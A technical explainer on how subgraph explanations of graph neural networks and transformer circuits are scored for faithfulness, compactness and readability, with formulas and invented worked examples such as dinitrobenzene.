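# Faithfulness and human interpretability in compact-subgraph explanations of neural networks

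## What a compact-subgraph explanation is and how it is judged

A compact-subgraph explanation accounts for a neural network's output by identifying a small part of a graph. In some cases the graph is the network's input. For example, if a network classifies a molecule, represented as a graph of atoms and bonds, as mutagenic (likely to cause mutations in DNA), the explanation is a handful of those atoms and bonds. In other cases the graph represents the network itself, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and the explanation consists of the few components that carry out a particular task. In both cases, researchers want the subgraph to match what the network does and to be readable by a person, but a subgraph can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other.

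### Subgraphs of the input

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. Every node arrives with a list of numbers, its features; for an atom these might encode the element. Each layer of the network then recomputes every node's numbers from its own and its neighbours', a scheme that researchers call message passing. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, go through eight GNN architectures. One of the simpler ones, GraphSAGE, has the update rule

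$$X_i' = W_1 X_i + W_2 \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{j \in N(i)} X_j ,$$

where $X_i$ holds the features of node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights that the network learns in training. After three such layers an atom's numbers depend on everything up to three bonds away. To classify a whole molecule, the GNN takes the mean, maximum or sum over all nodes and passes the resulting vector through an ordinary feed-forward network, which outputs a score for each class.

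After that much mixing, nobody can tell from the model's weights which atoms mattered. An input subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges from the graph the model received, is an attempt to identify them for one prediction. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) formally defines the task for a target graph $G_T$ as finding the connected subgraph $G' \subseteq G_T$ that best explains the prediction, subject to $|E(G')| \le B$. The cap $B$ on the number of edges is the explanation budget. Methods for finding $G'$ range from learned masks to tree search. Many first give every edge a weight between 0 and 1, and a user who wants a plain subgraph then keeps the $k$ heaviest edges.

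### Subgraphs of the model

Most language models use another architecture, the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which successive layers read from and add to. Attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs transform each position separately. Finally, the model turns the vector at the last position into logits, one unnormalised score for each possible next token.

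A model's computation graph has attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and the routes by which one feeds another as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Some of the heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the duplicated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

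An input subgraph explains a single input and doesn't show how the GNN combines the atoms it selects. A circuit describes how a computation runs across a whole task, which researchers define with a dataset of prompts. Removing atoms from a molecule gives the GNN another graph to process, but a transformer component can't be removed in the same way, because later components need a value from it as input. The experimenter has to replace its output with something else, which is called ablation. Wang and colleagues used each head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Replacing outputs with zero gave them noisy results. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that substituted activations still carry traces of the original input, and that setting components to zero is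 the stricter test. The choice matters because the same circuit can pass with one replacement and fail with another.

### Extraction and distillation

Input subgraphs and circuits usually come from extraction: the researcher keeps some parts of a graph and deletes the rest, so what remains is a piece of the input or of the model. Distillation instead builds a simpler object that reproduces the model's behaviour, such as a set of rules, a smaller network or a decision tree. That object is a surrogate when people read it in place of the original. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes how surrogate methods for GNNs work on a single input. They sample a dataset from the input's neighbourhood, fit a simple model to the GNN's behaviour on that dataset, and offer the simple model as the explanation.

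A surrogate can copy the answers and still arrive at them another way. Suppose (an invented case) that every molecule in the sample with a nitro group also contains a chlorine atom. A decision tree that checks for chlorine would then agree with a GNN that responds to nitro groups on every single molecule. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that researchers often score a surrogate by how accurately it mimics the original model's decisions, and that this practice rests on an assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The tree and the GNN in the example break it. (Confusingly, the mimicry score also goes by the name "fidelity", though it has nothing to do with the deletion scores fidelity+ and fidelity− below.)

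Extraction avoids that problem because the atoms or heads it returns exist in the model, but the model may not have relied on them.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, interpretability and compactness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a person already believes about the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a fictional system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon trust the content-word highlights and distrust the punctuation ones, so they make better decisions, even though no highlight has any connection with how the classifier reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst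 case for a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending score.

They conclude that human judgement should stay out of tests of faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human-supplied labels are unsuitable too, because they record what the model ought to use rather than what it does use. Yuan and colleagues apply the principle to graphs and say that an explainer should find the features that are important to the model, whatever people think of them.

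This affects how to read a common kind of benchmark, in which researchers plant a known pattern in artificial graphs and check whether the explainer finds it. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) treats this check as a test of plausibility. Its own model is faithful by construction, because the contributions it reports add up exactly to the model's score. The paper measures agreement with the planted pattern separately, by AUROC (the chance that a node inside the pattern gets a higher importance score than a node outside it, so 0.5 is guessing). On one dataset its model reaches 1.00, while integrated gradients, an older attribution method applied to an ordinary GNN, gets 0.22. Taken alone, the 0.22 could mean either that integrated gradients misdescribed the GNN or that the GNN had learned to rely on something other than the planted pattern. Yuan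 and colleagues add the same caution to their own benchmark results, calling the planted patterns reasonable approximations of the truth. Even such approximations are rarely available outside artificial data, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this as the reason faithfulness is so much harder to establish than plausibility.

Some users do want to learn about the world, and *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for evaluating GNN explainers, accounts for this in its scores. It compares predictions with the true label for users interested in the phenomenon, and with the model's original output for users interested in the model. The two comparisons differ when a GNN misclassifies a molecule, and only the one with the model's output measures faithfulness.

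Interpretability is how well a person can read and use the explanation. It differs from plausibility, since a chemist may recognise a nitro group at a glance and still doubt that it makes this molecule mutagenic. The direct way to measure interpretability is to test explanations on people, but many papers use a formula instead. In the formula of Verma and colleagues, the user supplies a library of motifs, which are small recurring patterns with a known meaning. The formula computes how nearly the explanation contains each motif, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds them up. The same explanation can therefore get different scores from different users, which seems right for a measure of readability. The weight is more awkward because it is positive for motifs that are more common in the predicted class and negative for motifs more typical of the other class. A perfectly legible motif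 from the other class therefore lowers the score, so the formula partly measures something closer to plausibility.

Compactness is just size. Yuan and colleagues measure it as sparsity,

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right),$$

where $|m_i|$ is the number of nodes, edges or features in the explanation of graph $i$ and $|M_i|$ is the number in the whole graph. Some limit on size is necessary, because the complete graph always reproduces the prediction perfectly and explains nothing. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) makes the point about its own datasets, where a large enough subgraph reaches high fidelity trivially. The sizes that methods return vary a good deal: on Cora, a network of papers that cite one another, the well-known method GNNExplainer averaged 18 nodes per explanation and the paper's own method averaged 2.

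Researchers use small size as a stand-in for readability because it is easy to count and because people cannot take in a diagram with hundreds of parts. Amara and colleagues fix a maximum number of edges for this reason, while conceding that there is no such thing as a good size for an explanation. Once a diagram is small enough to take in, though, size is a poor guide to readability. Yuan and colleagues show two small explanations for correct predictions by a GNN that predicts whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain. One is a short chain of carbon and nitrogen atoms and the other is a ring of them, and a reader who doesn't know chemistry can't interpret either. The same survey includes sentences represented as graphs with words as nodes, where an explainer picks out "has nothing fresh" from a negative film review, a phrase anyone can understand. Wang and colleagues' circuit,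 with 26 heads, has more parts than many size limits would allow for a molecule, but it is readable because the heads fall into seven classes, each with a function that can be described in a sentence.

### Scoring an input subgraph

The usual scores for faithfulness come from deletion. Let $f(G)_y$ be the probability that the GNN assigns to its originally predicted class $y$ on graph $G$, let $S$ be the explanation, and let $G \setminus S$ be the graph without it. In the probability version that Yuan and colleagues give, averaged over $N$ graphs,

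$$\text{fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\bigr), \qquad \text{fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\bigr).$$

Fidelity+ is the drop in predicted probability when the explanation is removed from the graph, and higher is better. Fidelity− is the drop when only the explanation is kept, and lower is better. A coarser version counts how often the predicted label changes and ignores smaller changes in probability. Both scores depend on the GNN's output for a graph with parts removed, which may be unlike anything in the training data (out of distribution). *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a case in which fidelity+ peaked after half the edges of the correct explanation had been removed.

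A high fidelity+ suggests that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low fidelity− that it is sufficient. The two can separate. Imagine a molecule with two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". Each group alone is sufficient, so its fidelity− is near zero. Neither is necessary, since the other remains when one goes, so its fidelity+ is near zero too. Amara and colleagues therefore combine the scores in a weighted harmonic mean, the characterisation score:

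$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fidelity}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{fidelity}^-}}, \qquad \text{or, with equal weights,} \qquad \frac{2 \cdot \text{fidelity}^+ \cdot (1 - \text{fidelity}^-)}{\text{fidelity}^+ + (1 - \text{fidelity}^-)} .$$

A harmonic mean is low when either of its inputs is low, so an explanation that contains only one of a molecule's two nitro groups scores badly. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) uses fidelity+ minus fidelity− for the same purpose.

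Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. One candidate explanation is a nitro group, which chemists associate with mutagenicity. The other is a set of atoms scattered across the molecule, with no name and no obvious chemical role. Both contain the same number of atoms.

| Invented example | Probability with the explanation alone | Probability with the explanation removed | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterisation score |
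|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Scattered atoms | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The characterisation score is $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95) \approx 0.74$ for the nitro group and $2 \times 0.70 \times 0.99 / (0.70 + 0.99) \approx 0.82$ for the scattered atoms, a subgraph that a chemist cannot name. The scattered atoms are better on both components of the score, so they rank higher under any choice of weights, and also under the plain difference (0.69 against 0.55). Sparsity does not separate the two subgraphs because they are the same size. A rule that explanations must be connected would exclude the scattered atoms, but a connected piece of the molecule without a name could easily take their place.

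The GNN may really respond to those scattered atoms, in which case the 0.82 is right and the chemist's preference for the nitro group is a matter of plausibility. Or the scattered atoms may score well only because the GNN reacts oddly to a molecule with atoms missing. The table doesn't show which is true. A user who wants the nitro group anyway can add an interpretability term to the objective, as Verma and colleagues do, and give it enough weight. On these numbers, doing so lowers the characterisation score by about 0.08, which may well be acceptable if the user knows about it.

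Anyone comparing fidelity scores across papers has to check what was deleted and whether higher or lower is better. Verma and colleagues define fidelity− as one minus the absolute change, so higher is better, and the nitro group above would score 0.95 instead of the 0.05 given by Yuan and colleagues' formula. *GDLNN* (2025), which compares several graph explainers, reports a single "Fidelity" for which lower is better. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces fidelity+ as the change after removing important nodes, but in the same paragraph defines it as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction.

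Using absolute values also makes a difference, though a less obvious one. Yuan and colleagues keep the sign, and in their tests the explainer SubgraphX gets a fidelity− of −0.11 on a dataset of tweets. This means that, on average, the GNN was more confident in its prediction when it received only the explanation than when it received the whole graph. The result looks better than a perfect score of 0 if the sign is kept, but counts as a mismatch if absolute values are used. The second reading seems more sensible for a measure of faithfulness.

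### Scoring a circuit

For circuits, the quantity under test is usually a logit difference, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Write $m(G)$ for its average in the full model, $m(C)$ for its average with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its average with everything ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the normalised form that has become common:

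$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

The subtraction removes credit for performance that the fully ablated model also achieves. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1. The circuit recovers 2 of the 3 points lost to ablation, or 0.67, while the plain ratio of circuit to full-model score is 0.75. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the absolute difference between the model's score and the circuit's. The difference was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so they say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

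Normalised faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though it looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in the larger Gemma-2-2b. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, and an enlarged set of 189 heads does better than the intact model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that push against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small. The target is 1, so a score of 3.48 means that the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

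Even a circuit that hits 1 can miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give a toy case, a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. One of the pair, alone, reproduces the model perfectly. They therefore ask for completeness as well: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model should have similar results, so that with $F$ for the average logit difference and $M$ for the full model,

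$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. In the toy case, let $K$ be the whole of the one circuit found. Nothing is left of the explanation, the model carries on with its spare, and the gap is large. GPT-2 small has spares of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the job. A simpler version of their circuit without the backups was about as faithful as the full one, and random choices of $K$ were enough to expose it as incomplete. The full circuit survived random choices, though a search for the most damaging $K$ found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

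Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the others such that removing $v$ after $K$ has a large effect, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$. Removing $K$ first accounts for backup components, whose effect shows only after the main components are gone. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed this test with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

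Papers also define these terms differently. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses minimality to mean choosing the smallest candidate circuit, which is the same as compactness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model. Yu and colleagues measure faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy on the task. To measure completeness, they delete the circuit and check whether the rest of the model drops to chance. Their completeness is the closest counterpart in this literature to fidelity+, and ordinary faithfulness is the closest to fidelity−. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this comparison, describing faithfulness as close to sufficiency and a complete circuit as both necessary and sufficient, because removing it removes the behaviour.

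None of the circuit scores measures whether a person can understand the circuit, and a good score can even lead to a wrong reading. Rai and colleagues combined two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuits for the separate tasks do not transfer. The addition circuit scores 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes. Yet a single circuit from the mixed dataset, with only 5% of the model's edges, scores 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 15% come from the addition circuit alone, 55% from the box circuit alone and 28% from both. This circuit is compact and faithful by the usual measure, but it does not implement a single algorithm, so a researcher who described it as one would be wrong.

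## Selecting a subgraph of the input

Fidelity and sparsity can rank candidate explanations, but a method must first generate the candidates. A molecule with 30 bonds has 2^30, or about a billion, possible selections of bonds, so nobody scores them all. Methods differ in how they avoid scoring every selection and in how they try to make the result readable. Some only penalise large explanations, while others consider only subgraphs that are connected or built from pieces on a list fixed in advance.

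The differences are easier to see in a small molecule such as 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) at each end. Without its hydrogens, it has 12 atoms and 12 bonds. Suppose a three-layer GNN gives it a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and would give 0.60 with one nitro group and 0.10 with none. Suppose also that the GNN recognises a nitro group only when both oxygens are present and ignores everything else. With these invented numbers and assumptions, the correct explanation is the two nitro groups, which are six atoms in two separate pieces.

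### GNNExplainer: a learned mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set the pattern for most later methods. They look for the subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$. Leaving out node features, which the method masks in a similar way, the objective is

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K_M ,$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the class, and $K_M$ is the explanation budget. The GNN's weights no longer change, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the task is to find the subgraph on which the GNN is most certain. Taken literally, this has a flaw: a subgraph that made the GNN certain of the opposite class would also have low entropy. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise for "why this label?" avoids the problem by maximising the probability of the predicted class $y$.

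Gradient descent can't work on a yes-or-no choice of edges, so every edge $e$ gets a learnable number $M_e$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The GNN then runs on the whole graph with each edge scaled by its weight. With the penalties written out, the loss is

$$L(M) = -\log P\bigl(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\bigr) + \lambda_1 \sum_e \sigma(M_e) + \lambda_2 \sum_e h\bigl(\sigma(M_e)\bigr),$$

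where $A$ is the table of which nodes share an edge, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. Readability comes in through the last two terms. The first of them charges for every edge, and the second is largest at a weight of 0.5, so it pushes each edge towards a clear yes or no. Finally, a threshold removes the edges with low weights. On real datasets Ying and colleagues set $K_M$ to 10.

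*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the same procedure as common to many explainers. The final cut is a weak point because, during training, the GNN is run only on a graph with every edge present at some fractional strength, so the procedure never checks the subgraph that the user receives. The theory doesn't resolve this problem either. Ying and colleagues justify replacing a distribution over subgraphs with a single soft mask by assuming convexity, but they concede that neural networks don't satisfy this assumption and rely on the method working in practice.

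In dinitrobenzene, the loss from the first term is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$ with both nitro groups and $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$ with one. Keeping the second group therefore lowers this loss by about 0.4 but adds the size penalty for two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. With a penalty of 0.1 per bond, the best mask keeps both groups. With 0.3 per bond, it keeps only one, and because the molecule is symmetrical, the mask's starting values determine which. Both runs explain the same GNN and differ only in the size penalty the user chose.

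*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) works out what the objective selects in a simple case, where the GNN's score for a node is a sum of one term per neighbour. Each term is the neighbour's input multiplied by the score's gradient with respect to that input. The optimum keeps exactly the edges whose term is positive, so in this case one could find them from the gradients without training a mask. The explanation therefore contains only evidence for the prediction and omits neighbours that lowered the score, even though the GNN used them.

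### PGExplainer: one network for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every graph. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) instead train one small network, PGExplainer, to produce masks for a whole dataset. For graph classification, PGExplainer takes the GNN's vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the two nodes an edge connects and outputs a score, $\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$. For node classification, it also receives the vector of the node being classified, because an edge may matter to one node but not to another.

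In training, the method draws random subgraphs in which a higher $\omega_{ij}$ makes an edge more likely to appear. A plain random draw has no gradient, so Luo and colleagues use a smooth substitute,

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$

whose values approach 0 or 1 as the temperature $\tau$ falls. At low temperatures the GNN is thus processing something close to real subgraphs, which should make the final cut to the top $k$ edges less of a jump than in GNNExplainer.

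PGExplainer also uses a different loss from GNNExplainer. It compares the GNN's full output on the sampled subgraph with its output on the original graph, using cross-entropy over all classes. For each sampled subgraph, this loss is lowest when the two outputs match, whereas GNNExplainer's loss keeps falling until the predicted class reaches a probability of 1. PGExplainer's target is more faithful because it doesn't reward a subgraph for making the GNN more confident than it was on the whole molecule.

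Luo and colleagues keep the size and entropy penalties from GNNExplainer. They also propose two further terms, which they leave out of their main experiments to keep the comparison fair. One is a budget penalty, $\text{ReLU}(\sum \hat e_{ij} - B)$, which is zero until the total edge weight exceeds $B$. The other pushes edges that share a node toward similar weights. It is meant to keep the selected subgraph connected, but two separate clusters satisfy it about as well as one, apart from some extra penalty at their borders.

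Sharing one network makes PGExplainer faster than GNNExplainer (up to 108 times faster in Luo and colleagues' tests) and its explanations more uniform, which helps anyone who reads many of them. However, two bonds whose ends have the same vectors must get the same weight. The two nitro groups of dinitrobenzene are symmetric, so PGExplainer ranks them equally. That suits the invented GNN here, but if a GNN needed only one nitro group, PGExplainer's weights could not show that either one would be enough.

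Luo and colleagues give an example from MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules labeled for mutagenicity, in which PGExplainer marks both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer marks carbon rings and part of one nitro group. They count the rings as an error because both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules commonly contain them. But this argument is about the dataset. If the GNN had learned to respond to rings, GNNExplainer's explanation would be more faithful.

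### SubgraphX: a search through connected subgraphs

A mask method scores edges one at a time, so the edges it keeps may not form a connected subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches only connected subgraphs, on the grounds that disconnected nodes are hard to understand. Readability therefore restricts which subgraphs can be candidates.

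The search moves down a tree whose root is the whole graph. Each step removes one node and its edges, and if this splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece. Removing one nitrogen from dinitrobenzene disconnects its two oxygens, so a single step reduces the graph from 12 atoms to nine. The search might next remove the ring carbon that held that nitrogen, and then that carbon's two neighbours. This leaves six atoms, a nitro group and three ring carbons. If the user has set the limit at six, the search stops there and scores the result.

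Monte Carlo tree search decides which branches are worth trying. At a tree node $N$ it takes the removal $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(N,a) + \lambda R(N,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(N,a_k)}}{1 + C(N,a)} ,$$

where $C$ counts previous visits, $Q$ is the average score of the endpoints reached through that removal, and $R$ is the score of the subgraph immediately after it. The second term shrinks with each visit, which sends the search to neglected branches early on and back to productive ones later. Yuan and colleagues run 20 passes and return the best endpoint.

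The score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and every other node as a player of its own. With $P$ for the set of players and $f$ for the GNN's probability,

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The players join in random order, and $\phi$ is the average increase in the prediction when the candidate joins. Nodes that have not yet joined stay in the graph with their features set to zero, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure.

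When the six-atom candidate joins, the prediction rises by 0.50 if the other nitro group is incomplete and by 0.30 if all three of its atoms are already in. The second case happens in a quarter of the orders, so the score is $0.75 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.45$. The actual program would report 0.50 because, to save time, it lets only nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate join, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers, and blanks out all the others. The far oxygens are four bonds away and the GNN has three layers, so the second nitro group is never complete. The shortcut is based on the fact that nodes more than $L$ steps apart exchange no messages. But a GNN that classifies whole graphs pools all its nodes at the end, where distant groups can still interact, and Shapley values were used to capture such interactions.

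On 50 molecules of about 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer once trained. Summing over every coalition took more than ten hours, so some shortcut is unavoidable. A version of SubgraphX that sampled from the whole graph took 865 seconds, but it also drew ten times as many samples, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

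Yuan and colleagues show two MUTAG molecules in which SubgraphX picks out carbon rings, and they count this as a success because chemists associate carbon rings, as well as nitro groups, with mutagenicity. Luo and colleagues had treated picking out carbon rings as a mistake. The two papers explain different GNNs, trained on versions of MUTAG with 188 and 4,337 molecules, so both answers could be faithful. Both papers judge the explanations by their chemistry, which can support either verdict.

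### MotifExplainer: a list of allowed pieces

A connected subgraph may still be a fragment that nobody has a name for. Yu and Gao (2022), in *MotifExplainer*, criticize SubgraphX for this and build explanations only from motifs. Their procedure addresses readability first, through the rules that cut the graph into pieces before any scoring.

For molecules, the rules can come from RECAP or BRICS, two established algorithms for breaking compounds into chemically sensible fragments. For other graphs, Yu and Gao offer a general rule: every cycle is a motif, cycles that share more than two nodes merge, and each remaining edge is its own motif. This gives 148 distinct motifs for MUTAG and 1,584 for a dataset of proteins. The protein list is too long for anyone to know every motif by sight, so a motif's inclusion is little evidence that a person can interpret it.

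The next step feeds each motif on its own through the GNN's message-passing layers, which gives a vector $m_j$. An attention layer compares it with the vector $h$ of the whole graph:

$$s_j = m_j^{\top} W h, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad h' = \sum_j \alpha_j m_j .$$

The GNN's own classifier then makes a prediction from $h'$, and training adjusts $W$ until this prediction agrees with the one from $h$. The explanation has no fixed size limit and consists of all motifs with $\alpha_j > \sigma/t$, where $t$ is the number of motifs in the graph and $\sigma$ is now a threshold that the user sets. The paper's MUTAG experiments use values of $\sigma$ between 1 and 2.

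Under the general rule, dinitrobenzene has seven motifs: the ring, two carbon–nitrogen bonds and four nitrogen–oxygen bonds. The nitro group is not a motif, but Yu and Gao point out that their method still finds nitro groups on MUTAG by selecting the separate bonds, and they present this as a way to discover motifs. Whether this works depends on the GNN. Theirs presumably responds to the bonds individually. The invented GNN responds only to a whole nitro group, so the attention layer should not be expected to favour a lone nitrogen–oxygen bond.

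Identical pieces also split the attention between them. If the GNN ignores bond types, the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds produce the same vector and so get the same attention, which can't exceed 0.25 each. All four can pass the threshold when $\sigma = 1$ (1/7, or 0.14), but none can when $\sigma = 2$ (2/7, or 0.29), however much the GNN relies on them. Listing the nitro group as a single entry would avoid both problems, but someone would have to know in advance to include it.

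### Grouping edges without a fixed list

*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GVEX, a method that looks for patterns only after it has selected subgraphs. GVEX selects the nodes with the most influence on the GNN's output, within limits that the user sets for each class. It then searches the resulting subgraphs for common patterns that together cover all the selected nodes. The reader gets both a short list of patterns and the underlying subgraphs, which can include unfamiliar ones because the selection doesn't depend on having a name for them.

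*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeExplainer, which groups edges before scoring them, using only the shape of the graph. It takes the $\sqrt n$ best-connected nodes as centres and assigns every other node to a centre by breadth-first search. It then tries to split each block in two, and accepts the split if the edge-to-node ratios of the two halves add up to more than the ratio of the whole block. Next, it deletes each block, and each edge between blocks, and records the drop in the GNN's score. The explanation consists of the blocks and connecting edges whose deletion lowers the score by more than deleting an average single edge does. The method has no settings, so the user cannot control the size of the explanation.

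The splitting rule keeps a nitro group whole but breaks up a benzene ring. A nitro group has two bonds and three atoms, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting it into a bonded pair and a single oxygen gives ratios that sum to $0.50 + 0 = 0.50$, which is lower, so the group stays whole. A benzene ring has a ratio of 1, and splitting it into two chains of three carbons gives $0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33$, so the ring breaks up. SeeExplainer can still return a ring if all its pieces pass the final test, but it never scores the ring as a unit, which is odd for a method meant to keep meaningful groups together.

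The paper motivates grouping with the nitro group, which is supposed to contribute more than the sum of its edges' contributions, but whether it does depends on the GNN. In the dinitrobenzene example, deleting one nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers the prediction by 0.30 because it destroys the group. Deleting both of the group's bonds also lowers it by 0.30, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects. Grouping helps in the opposite case, when either of two edges is enough to maintain the prediction and deleting only one has no effect, provided that both edges are in the same block.

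### Self-explaining GNNs

All the methods so far explain a GNN that is already trained. A self-explaining GNN makes the selection part of the model. In the basic design, a selector takes the whole graph as input and weights its nodes or edges, much as PGExplainer's network does, and a classifier makes its prediction from the selected part. The two are trained together on a loss that adds a size penalty to the classification error. If the discarded atoms never reach the classifier, the explanation must be sufficient for the classifier's prediction.

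Information from outside the selected subgraph can still reach the classifier in two ways. First, if the selector picks nodes after message passing, their vectors already contain information about neighbours that the explanation leaves out. Second, the selector takes the whole graph as input, so it could learn to pass on an oxygen atom whenever the whole molecule looks mutagenic and a carbon atom whenever it doesn't, and the classifier could learn this code. The explanation would then show exactly what the classifier used, but the reasons for the prediction would remain inside the selector. A strict size penalty favours such codes because they need only one atom.

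Some models also learn typical subgraphs, or prototypes, for each class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* tests two of them, ProtGNN and PGIB, by masking the prototypes with the highest weights. If the prototypes explain the classes faithfully, masking them should change the predictions a great deal. The paper reports that neither model meets this standard. Its own model, GraphOracle, collects candidate subgraphs with short random walks from the best-connected nodes. It measures the similarity between each graph's vector $z_G$ and every candidate's vector $z_S$ as $\exp(-\lVert z_G - z_S\rVert^2 / 2\theta^2)$, where $\theta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and classifies the graph from these similarities. An added penalty pushes each candidate towards a single class. Avoiding tree search makes training up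 to 12.76 times faster.

GraphOracle takes its explanation from the weights that connect candidates to classes in the last layer. This is exact if there is only one layer, but additional layers mix the similarities, so a weight in the last layer no longer corresponds to one subgraph. Unlike the basic design, GraphOracle also computes $z_G$ from the complete graph. This affects faithfulness because a molecule can be similar to a candidate that it doesn't contain.

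### What each constraint rules out

| Method (invented example) | Result for dinitrobenzene | Atoms | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, small size penalty | Both nitro groups | 6 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The same mask, largest connected piece only | One nitro group | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Connected search, at most 6 atoms | One nitro group, three ring carbons | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Connected search, at most 10 atoms | Both nitro groups, four ring carbons | 10 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
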